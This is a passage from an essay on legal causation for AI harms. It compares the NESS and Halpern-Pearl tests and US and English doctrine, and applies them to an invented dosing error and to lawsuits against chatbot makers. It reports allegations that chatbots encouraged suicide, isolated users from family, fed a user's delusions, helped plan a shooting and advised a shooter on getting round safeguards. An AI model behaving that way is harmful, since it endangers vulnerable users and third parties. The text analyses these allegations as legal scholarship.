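The test differs from the but-for test because its second step lets the investigator leave T out of the set even though T was present. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, therefore call the but-for test a test of "strong necessity" and the NESS test one of "weak necessity". Wright's account allows for causes in cases of overdetermination, but Mackie's very similar INUS account does not, as Fumerton and Kress point out.

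In the preemption variant, M is still a necessary element of {M, C, A}. The misprinted table on the wall seems not to count as a cause, because it could lead to an overdose only if somebody read it, and nobody did. Most people would want this result, but critics doubt that Wright's account justifies it.

### Does "sufficient" already mean "causes"?

In the critics' case, a ship cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed across the channel. A second bridge, further up, has also collapsed. Wright holds that the second collapse did not cause the delay, since the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress reply that the second collapse, the ship's position below it and the lack of any other route together guaranteed that the ship would not arrive. The second collapse therefore counts as a cause under the wording of the test.

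The same argument applies to the unread table. The doctor was certain to open it if the model gave no dose, and the model was not going to give her the right one. Together with the misprint, the omitted check and the disabled alarm, these facts were enough to produce the overdose, whether the model gave the wrong figure or none. They would not have been enough without the misprint, so the unread table counts as a cause of the overdose.

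Wright answers that a set of conditions must be *causally* sufficient for an effect, not just guarantee it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes his explanation that a causal law, which people discover by observation, lists the conditions that bring about an effect and runs only from those conditions to the effect. A falling barometer may guarantee a storm without producing it. Similarly, no causal process ran from the misprint to the prescription.

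Fumerton and Kress anticipated this answer and thought it had a serious drawback. They write that a test relying on causal sufficiency is "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation".

This seems a fair criticism of NESS as a definition, but it matters much less to an investigator. An investigator with the model's log, the doctor's order screen and the witnesses' accounts already knows a good deal about how the figure reached the prescription, and needs a rule for deciding which conditions contributed. The criticism does show a limit of the NESS test, which can't settle a dispute about whether the doctor looked at the table.

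Fumerton and Kress also object that nothing is sufficient for an outcome that depends on chance. Their example is a bomb set off by radioactive decay, like the one Anscombe took from Feynman. Planting it passes the but-for test but fails the NESS test, because it was not part of any set of conditions sufficient for the explosion. If somebody else had also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later, planting the first bomb would fail both tests. In the dosing case, M, C and A are sufficient for the overdose, but an overdose may not injure the patient. It is therefore safer to apply the NESS test to the overdose and use probabilities for the link between the overdose and the injury.

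### Beckers's counterfactual version

Beckers restates Wright's test using structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on the others. The rule for H above is one such equation. He treats these equations as bundles of causal laws, so the model includes the direction Wright wanted. This makes the test precise, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because whoever writes the equations already assumes what can cause what.

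The restatement also exposed a strange result of Wright's test, which follows chains of causes. Suppose the model gives no answer, so the doctor opens the table, and the patient gets the overdose. The model's silence caused her to open the table, and opening the table caused the overdose, so the silence counts as a cause. But if the only alternative was a wrong answer, the silence left the patient no worse off.

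Beckers therefore also requires that a cause produce the effect along some path, and that some alternative to it would not have produced the same effect along that path or part of it. In his example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot kills directly, whereas his failure to shoot would have killed only through the supervisor, which is a different path, so his shot is a cause. The model's wrong answer is a cause for the same reason. It led directly to the overdose, while its silence would have done so only through the table.

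Whether a refusal caused a harm depends on which other responses the investigator considers. If the model's only alternative was a wrong answer, its refusal did not cause the overdose, because the wrong answer would also have led to the overdose, through fewer of the same steps. If the model could also have given the correct dose, the refusal was a cause, because the correct dose would have prevented the overdose.

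### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built their definition of causation on the but-for test. In their definition, one event causes another if it passes that test when certain other facts are held fixed. Versions of the definition differ on which facts an investigator may hold fixed, and at what values.

The original (2001) and updated (2005) versions allow the investigator to suppose, within limits, that other things had been different. If the table had been correct, M would have made the difference between harm and no harm, so M is a cause. T is also a cause by the same reasoning.

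Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the rule stricter. The investigator may now hold other facts only at the values they actually had. The table was in fact wrong, so nobody may suppose that it was right. There are three conditions:

- The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
- Changing the suspected cause, while holding some set of other facts (possibly none) as they actually were, would have prevented the harm.
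- No smaller part of the suspected cause would meet the first two conditions.

Changing M alone does not prevent the overdose, whichever facts we hold. Changing M and T together does. The cause is therefore the pair {M, T}, and M is only part of a cause, although C and A are each causes in their own right. This resembles Mackie's cluster. Halpern sees an advantage in it, because the definition now distinguishes a harm that needed both conditions from one that needed either. He adds that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense. (A measure called the degree of responsibility puts a number on this difference.)

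In the preemption variant, M is a full cause. The doctor did not read the table. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that the model had given no figure, the doctor would have had no figure from either source, and there would have been no overdose. Halpern's example is a bottle that Suzy's rock shatters just before Billy's equally accurate rock arrives. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the cause and Billy's is not part of any cause.

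These answers depend on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern shows that each of two sufficient causes becomes a full cause if the causal model has separate variables for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". He considers this a strength, because adding those variables implies that we care how the harm came about. But he also shows that adding just one of them can make one of the two a full cause and exclude the other entirely. In the dosing case, the table's publisher could add a variable for "the table alone misled her", which would make the AI model a full cause and exclude the table. The developer could get the opposite result by adding a variable for "the AI model alone misled her" instead.

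Such an analysis should therefore include its list of variables and the reasons for choosing them. The philosopher Enno Fischer makes the related point in *Broken brakes and dreaming drivers* (2024) that courts can use these definitions only if somebody can supply a suitable model of the case.

### What American courts ask

American courts use the but-for test almost everywhere. Robertson (2009) quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi on its "virtual universality". Under this test, conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test appears in section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that is not binding but that many judges follow. Section 27 makes an exception when several acts occur and each would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time without the others. In that case, each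 act counts as a factual cause.

If the doctor read both figures, section 27 makes each of them a factual cause. The section doesn't refer to sufficient sets, but its commentary covers more than the two-fires case. In one illustration, three people each carelessly lean on a parked car, which rolls over the edge of a mountain. None of them could have moved it alone, but any two could have. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet all three are causes. The NESS test gives the same answer, because each push is necessary to a sufficient set made up of that push and one other.

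California's courts instead ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. Under an optional sentence in the instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out when each of several independent causes was enough to produce the harm. The Californian test therefore includes the but-for test in ordinary cases. In the case with two wrong figures, a jury would decide whether the model's answer had contributed more than trivially.

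In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) attacks the phrase "substantial factor" for combining the question of whether something contributed to a harm with the question of whether the contribution was important enough for liability. He mainly criticises the American Law Institute's earlier Restatements, which used the phrase, but also the California Supreme Court's decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), about a child who drowned. The court stopped the use of an instruction on "proximate cause", partly because a study had found that almost a quarter of people misunderstood the term, some taking it to mean an "approximate cause". The instruction it approved instead defined a legal cause as a cause that is a substantial factor, which, as Wright says, gives jurors no test. He also points out that the case did not need a special test, since every negligent act in it was a but-for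 cause.

A jury asked whether a chatbot's answer was "substantial" may be influenced by how shocking the answer was, which has no bearing on whether it contributed to the harm. Wright reports that Robertson would keep the phrase only for cases in which several forces were each enough to cause the harm. That would limit the danger, but asking directly whether each force was enough would be clearer.

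### *Burrage* and criminal statutes

Criminal courts can be stricter. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had sold heroin to a long-time drug user, who took it with several other drugs and died. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug the defendant supplied. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but they could not say that the user would have lived without it.

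The trial court had told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, but the Supreme Court held that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation and overturned the part of the sentence that depended on the death. A small contribution can still meet this test. For example, a poison that kills a man already weakened by several diseases is a but-for cause if he would have lived without it.

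The Court did not decide whether a drug that was sufficient by itself to cause death would satisfy the statute, because nobody had shown that the heroin alone would have killed the user. *Burrage* therefore doesn't settle the case of the two wrong figures, where either figure was enough given that the check was omitted and the alarm was off. It applies more directly to a case in which a chatbot's advice was one of several influences on a person and nobody can say whether the person would have acted without it. Under a criminal statute with similar wording, proof that the advice contributed would not be enough. The decision interprets the words of a statute, so it does not bind a state court hearing a negligence claim.

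### The UK Legal Statement

The Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms is the fullest treatment of these questions for AI cases in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published it on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The Taskforce is a LawTech UK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Six barristers wrote the Statement, which the Taskforce says covers "non-deliberate AI harms under English private law".

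Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) emphasises that the Statement is not binding. It may still carry weight, because courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, 2026). The Statement concludes overall that England does not need a special liability regime for AI, according to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). It also discusses carelessness by the injured person.

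The drafters start with the but-for test for factual causation. According to Mills & Reeve, they accept that the opacity of AI systems can make it hard to show why something happened, but regard the problem as no worse than in other fields. They expect experts to help by running experiments, such as changing the prompts and comparing the outputs.

An English court may also judge a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's own breach of duty made the facts hard to prove (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). The Statement suggests that this could apply when a developer should have recorded a system's inputs but did not. A missing log could therefore count against a hospital that should have kept the doctor's exchange with the model.

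### Material contribution in England

The final Statement adds a passage on "material contribution to damage", an English doctrine that can make a party liable without but-for causation. Lawyers' summaries of the passage describe its conditions differently:

| Summary | When the doctrine applies |
|---|---|
| Mandagere | Several wrongdoers acted, and the damage would not have occurred but for their collective action |
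| Mills & Reeve | Several wrongdoers each contributed to a harm that would have occurred in any event |
| Mishcon de Reya | Several parties each contributed in breach of duty, and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient |

The first two conditions are compatible, despite appearing contradictory, if "in any event" means "even without this one defendant". On that reading, the model's wrong answer and the misprinted table meet both conditions if the developer and the publisher were both at fault. The patient would still have been harmed if only one of the errors had been made, but not if neither had. If "in any event" meant "even if nobody had done wrong", the case would not meet Mandagere's condition.

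The third description, from Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), is narrower because it cannot cover a harm with only two contributors. If the first contribution was not necessary, the second was sufficient, at least in the circumstances. A case in which no contribution was necessary or sufficient therefore needs at least three contributors, like the people who leaned on the car. Read strictly, the description would exclude the dosing case with two wrong figures, which seems odd because each contributor there did more towards the harm than anyone who leaned on the car.

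*New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Statement's own example, in which two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together take the pollution above a threshold. In this form, the example does not resolve the matter. If neither discharge alone would have crossed the threshold, both were necessary, and the ordinary but-for test is enough. The doctrine is needed only if either discharge alone would have crossed it.

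Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both report that the Supreme Court recently endorsed the doctrine as a more general principle, but neither names the decision. The closest match is probably *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), about insurance for businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Court held that each case of the disease could count as a cause of the national restrictions, although no single case was necessary or sufficient for them. It compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. That reasoning fits the Statement's passage well, but the Court was interpreting insurance contracts, so applying it to a negligence claim against an AI developer would extend it beyond what the Court decided.

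The Court of Appeal has been more cautious in injury cases. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a worker who developed Parkinson's disease blamed a solvent he had used at work. According to ICLR's report, the trial judge found it enough that the employer's breach had made a material contribution to the disease, whether or not the worker would have become ill anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed that this doctrine can apply to a disease whose severity does not depend on the amount of exposure, but it allowed the employer's appeal because the causes of Parkinson's disease were too uncertain. A claimant must prove that the breach contributed to the harm before a court can consider whether the contribution was material.

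According to LexisNexis, the court in *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025), a clinical negligence case, said that judges should first apply the but-for test and turn to material contribution only if that test does not produce an answer for either side. In the dosing case, the but-for test does produce an answer, which is that the model's output was not necessary for the harm, so a developer could argue that the inquiry should end there. The patient would reply that the rule was meant for cases where the evidence is uncertain, whereas here the facts are known and the test itself gives the wrong result. The patient has the better argument in principle, but nobody can be sure it will succeed until an English court decides such a case.

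### The *Fairchild* exception

English lawyers distinguish material contribution from the rule in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and no one could show scientifically which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a worker to prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the *risk* of the disease.

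The dosing case is different because we know that the doctor received both wrong figures and relied on them. It would resemble *Fairchild* if she had received the tenfold dose from one of two models and nobody could find out which. Even then, the uncertainty would come from a lost log rather than a limit of science. Mandagere reports that the Statement suggests the "black box" nature of AI might sometimes make it scientifically impossible to establish what would have happened otherwise, and that a court might then relax the usual test. This suggestion concerns possible future cases and does not describe current law.

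### Causing a harm and owing damages

Even if the model's answer was a cause of the harm, the patient may not be entitled to damages. In *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* (2022), Wright argues for a separate limit on damages when the harm would have occurred even if nobody had acted wrongfully. Suppose the table was wrong through no one's fault, because it followed the best research available when the hospital printed it. The model's answer would still be a cause under the NESS test, but the developer could argue that the patient is no worse off than if everyone had acted properly.

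That defence fails if the publisher of the table was careless, because the patient would have been safe if no one had done wrong. Wright believes courts often apply this limit but call it the but-for test, which would explain why they sometimes seem to deny that an obvious cause was a cause. The limit is controversial, and he criticises a draft of the American Law Institute's work on remedies for rejecting it.

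### "The answer was available elsewhere"

AI developers can offer a version of the same defence. Suppose a person asks a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous together and uses the answer to poison somebody. The developer then points out that the same information was on a public website, which corresponds to the unread table.

Gardner's entry discusses a man who sells a gun to a killer who could have got another one elsewhere. Under the NESS test, the sale is a cause because the killer used that gun. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to call such help a cause, so the result is open to dispute. But if the test is right, a chatbot's answer can contribute to harm even when the same information was available elsewhere.

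Under the but-for test, the defence can succeed only if the developer shows that, without the chatbot, the person was likely to look for the information, find it, understand it and act on it. Showing that the information could have been found is not enough. In an invented example, suppose that after a refusal the person had an 80% chance of continuing to look, a 50% chance of then finding the information, and a 70% chance of then going ahead. The chance of the same harm without the chatbot is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28%. The output was therefore necessary with a probability of 72%, even though the information was public.

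The evidence for these figures will usually come from what the person did. Someone who already had the web page open probably did not need the chatbot, but someone who had searched for days without success probably did. An investigator should also compare the whole answer with the whole page, because a chatbot may collect facts that were scattered over twenty sources, correct the user's mistakes or adapt the instructions to what the user has at home.

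A model may also provide more than information. According to Mandagere, the claimants in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit over a suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged Mr. Raine's suicidal thinking, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Even if the facts about methods were publicly available, that would not answer the allegations about encouragement and isolation, because a reference page neither encourages nor isolates its reader.

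California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses the weaker question. It requires developers to plan for and report on "catastrophic risk", which covers certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer does not have to show that anyone would have found or used that other source, but it cannot rely on a rival's model giving the same answer.

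That is a reasonable limit on what developers must plan for, because they have to decide before any particular user exists. It is a poor guide to causation after a harm, because a model's answer can fall within the exclusion even if a particular person would not have been hurt without that answer.

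## Does a person's decision to act on the output end the developer's responsibility?

A person's decision to act on a model's output can end the developer's liability, but often it doesn't, because the developer may have had a duty to guard against that kind of decision.

A party whose careless act was a factual cause of harm is not liable for everything that follows from it. This limit is called the scope of liability, though many courts still call it proximate or legal causation. Suppose a careless driver bruises a pedestrian, and lightning then strikes the ambulance on the way to hospital and burns the pedestrian. The careless driving was necessary for the burns, but no court would make the driver pay for them. An intervening act is a human act or other event that comes between the first cause and the harm. If it takes the harm outside the first party's liability, American lawyers call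 it a superseding cause and English lawyers say that it breaks the chain of causation.

### The defence, premise by premise

In its simplest form, the developer's defence has three premises:

1. The person who acted on the output chose freely.
2. A free choice is a new cause of whatever follows.
3. A new cause ends the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier.

Hart and Honoré gave the argument its best-known support. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. As the flames are dying, a second man, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people would say that the second man caused the forest fire, although the cigarette was just as necessary. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, they would blame the first man. Hart and Honoré argue that we stop tracing a harm backwards when we reach an act that was "free,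 deliberate and informed".

Many real decisions don't fit that description, which is a problem for the first premise. The doctor in the dosing case prescribes freely and deliberately, but she isn't informed, because she believes the dose is right. She chose to follow the model's figure, but she didn't choose to give an overdose. A man who attacks a relative because he has delusions about her may not be informed either, and a child's choice may be neither informed nor fully free. Someone who plans a shooting for months and wants people to die usually does fit the description.

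The second premise is ambiguous. If "a new cause" means one more necessary condition, the premise is true but doesn't help the developer. It helps only if it means that the harm begins with the person's choice and that everything earlier was background. The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected this view in *Causing Voluntary Actions*. He argued that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and that the more the act was to be expected, the less reason we have to stop tracing the harm's causes at that act.

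Hart and Honoré thought that other people could also be responsible for harm someone freely chose to do, either because they gave that person a reason to do it, for instance by persuading or deceiving them, or because they gave that person the opportunity. Someone who talks a friend into arson shares responsibility for the fire, even if the friend lit it freely. Both grounds could apply to a chatbot's developer, since a reply may encourage a user to act or supply information that makes the act possible.

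The third premise is the weakest. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed. The court still held the decorator liable, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out.

American law has a general version of this rule in section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. When somebody else's independent act is also a factual cause of the harm, the first party is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of a hunter who hands a child a loaded shotgun. The hunter is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, because the gun's weight is not what made handing it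 over careless.

Under a closely related rule, a foreseeable act does not break the chain of causation. California, where many of the chatbot cases are pending, has a standard jury instruction for defendants who blame the harm on another person's crime. The defendant has to prove that the person committed the crime, and that the defendant neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit that type of crime.

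Foreseeability is a hard test to apply to a product with hundreds of millions of users, because almost any behavior can be expected from some of them. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate, reported by Particle News, that hundreds of thousands of its weekly users showed signs of serious mental-health trouble. The company could therefore foresee that some users would come to harm, but not which ones. Whether that is enough depends on what the claimant says the company should have done. A safer design protects people without the company having to identify them, so a general risk is reason enough to adopt it. But to warn the police, the company needs a name and some reason to worry about that person. A developer's reply that it "could not have known" what a user was planning is therefore a better answer to a claim that it failed to warn the police than to a claim that its design was defective.

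### A professional who relies on the output

The doctor's reliance in the dosing case was highly foreseeable. The developer sold the model to answer dosing questions, so it must have expected doctors to prescribe the doses the model supplied. It should also have expected busy doctors to skip some checks. Care over doses matters because patients may receive them, as this patient did. The doctor's carelessness may make her and the hospital liable too, but it does not end the developer's liability.

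The developer has a better argument if it had good reason to count on the check. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Atkin said that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care when its goods reach them with no reasonable possibility of examination on the way. Later English courts asked whether the manufacturer could reasonably expect an examination that would reveal the defect. If the hospital had agreed to a compulsory check and the developer had no sign that doctors were skipping it, the developer could rely on those cases. An instruction in small print to verify every dose would help the developer much less, especially if its own usage data showed doctors accepting figures within seconds.

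Some choices by the doctor would probably end the developer's liability. If she knew the figure was ten times too high and prescribed it to hurt the patient, her act would be both free and informed, and the risk that someone will use a wrong dose to commit murder is not what makes the dosing error careless. It is harder to decide the case of a doctor who noticed that the figure looked absurd and went ahead anyway, and courts would probably disagree about how reckless she must be for the developer's liability to end.

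In the nearest real case, no doctor stood between the model and the patient. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. If she followed the schedule because she thought it was safe, her decision was no more informed than the doctor's in the dosing case. OpenAI also could not say that it had expected a professional to check the schedule, unless it had reason to think she would show it to one.

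### A user who harms themselves

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that ended other people's liability, but they made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that a person whose negligence causes a mental illness leading to suicide can be liable if the illness left the victim unable to control the impulse. If the victim could still understand and control the act, the suicide is an independent cause, so the wrongdoer is not liable. Courts also make an exception for hospitals and jails, which have the person in their care.

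In the English case *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk took his own life in a cell. The House of Lords assumed that he was of sound mind and still held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to prevent it. That duty would have been meaningless if breaching it could never make them liable.

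A chatbot company has no one in custody, so the dispute is over whether it owes a comparable duty. Defendants can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a young man had no duty to prevent his suicide. Claimants can reply that the company, unlike the pastors, designed and sold a product.

The fullest ruling on this point came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to a character on the Character.AI app. According to Tech Justice Law, which helps bring such cases, she argues that his suicide was the "predictable result" of months of manipulation by the app's characters. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed.

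The defendants argued that they owed the boy no duty. The judge noted that in Florida a duty to prevent suicide ordinarily depends on custody or control of the person, and that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control over an app the same way. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control it, and the judge held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged such a risk. The court had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, so its ruling on duty did not include a finding that the app caused the death.

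Causation came up mainly in the claim that the companies had failed to warn. Under Florida law, the missing warning must be the proximate cause of the injury, and a claimant who ignored a warning or already knew of the risk loses. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and the judge accepted this as sufficient. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether a parent who wasn't the app's user would have seen the warning. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence that a warning would have reached her and that she could then have kept her son off the app.

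The judge also allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Either way, the distinction changes the but-for test. A jury would have had to ask what would have happened if the app had checked the boy's age, rather than if the character had replied differently.

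No jury will decide either question in that case, because Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement covered several families' suits, that its terms were undisclosed, and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

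*Raine v. OpenAI* may test the intervening-act defence more directly. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged and isolated him as well as giving him information. Particle News reports that OpenAI's answer cited Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for other people's content, and risk factors that existed before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also blamed misuse of the product.

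When OpenAI cites the user's pre-existing risk factors, it disputes factual cause by suggesting that he might have died without ChatGPT. When it cites misuse, it accepts for the sake of argument that ChatGPT contributed to his death, but argues that his own conduct should end its liability. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources more than a hundred times could help either side. It is evidence that the company tried to protect him, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger. To rely on a break in the chain of causation, OpenAI would have to argue that this same danger was unforeseeable.

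Many similar suits have followed. A February 2026 order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco in a single proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer, and that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This count is good evidence that the theme was persistent. Determining whether the boy brought the idea to the chatbot or got it there would require knowing the order of the messages and what he had said and written earlier.

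### A user who attacks others

The developer's defence that a person chose to act on the output is strongest when that person attacks someone else. The attacker usually acts deliberately, the victim may never have used the product, and people generally have no duty to stop a stranger's crime. The main American exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient, and no settled authority extends it to chatbot companies.

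In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, the user had allegedly discussed the victim with the chatbot. The user, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). The case is part of the coordinated proceeding in California.

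Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate federal case, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before the deaths (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause the case. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he did so because the state case would not resolve all the claims, so the ruling did not concern causation.

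The two suits rely on the same man's conversations, but one treats him as the attacker and the other as a victim. If the evidence shows that delusions had left him unable to make an informed choice, the first premise of the defence fails in both. If he could still choose, his mother's estate would have to argue that his attack on her was among the risks that made the product's design careless. If proved, the allegation that the replies directed his delusions at her would support that argument, because it would make her a foreseeable victim rather than someone who happened to be nearby.

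In the Florida State University case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged and helped to plan the April 2025 shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company's position is that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor has filed another federal suit.

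OpenAI's argument depends on what it means for a company to know something. If the widow is right that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, the plan was in OpenAI's records, although perhaps no employee ever read it. A court could ask what a reasonable company would have set its software to detect. The answer concerns fault, but it also settles much of the argument over the intervening act, because it is hard to call an attack unforeseeable if a reasonable company's software would have flagged it.

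The Tumbler Ridge suits differ because OpenAI employees knew something about the attacker's activity beforehand. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. The first seven suits reached a federal court in San Francisco in April. According to Michigan Public (2026), they claim that OpenAI negligently failed to tell the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", and that it supplied a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported thirty more complaints in September from people who were at the school. The government of British Columbia is also suing.

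These plaintiffs make two causal claims, which need different evidence. The claim about the product depends on how the actual conversations differ from those a safer ChatGPT would have produced. The claim about the missing report requires more assumptions. The police would have had to receive the report, take it seriously, and do something that was still effective eight months later. The flagged account helps the plaintiffs show that an attack was foreseeable, but it doesn't show what the police would have done.

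In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises issues about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The motion is about where to hold the trial, but these issues could easily be presented later as other causes of the shooting. If they are, each should be put to the same test as ChatGPT's replies.

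In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, apart from those about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Before the order, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an item the shooter had made for her gun and advised her on getting round its safeguards. Both sides should be able to use the logs to check such reports.

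As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output was a legal cause of a suicide or an attack. Plaintiffs are filing suits faster than courts are ruling on them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one October week.

### Misuse and autonomous acts in English law

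The UK Legal Statement applies existing English law to AI, so the ordinary rules on harm caused by third parties apply to a developer when a criminal misuses its system. The leading case is *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), in which vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable, largely because it did not know that people had already been lighting fires inside. Lord Goff said that people generally have no duty to prevent others from deliberately doing damage, but he allowed exceptions, including where the defendant has a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim, or has created a source of danger that others may foreseeably exploit.

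The comparison suggests that a developer would usually not be liable for an isolated and well-disguised misuse of a general-purpose model. That would change if the developer had received reports of the same misuse and had not fixed the weakness, as it would have for an owner who knew about the earlier fires.

Suppose that the hospital's agent calculates the dose and sends the order itself, with no person between the system and the harm. The Statement starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality and can't itself be liable. If so, it is hard to see how the agent's decision could count as the free choice of another person, and so as an intervening act. The developer had a duty to take care over the product's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is called autonomous. Unpredictable behaviour may still help the developer to show that it took reasonable care or could not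 have foreseen this kind of harm.

California's AB 316, a 2025 statute, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others, so arguments about what a human user did remain available.

### New York's clause on intervening people

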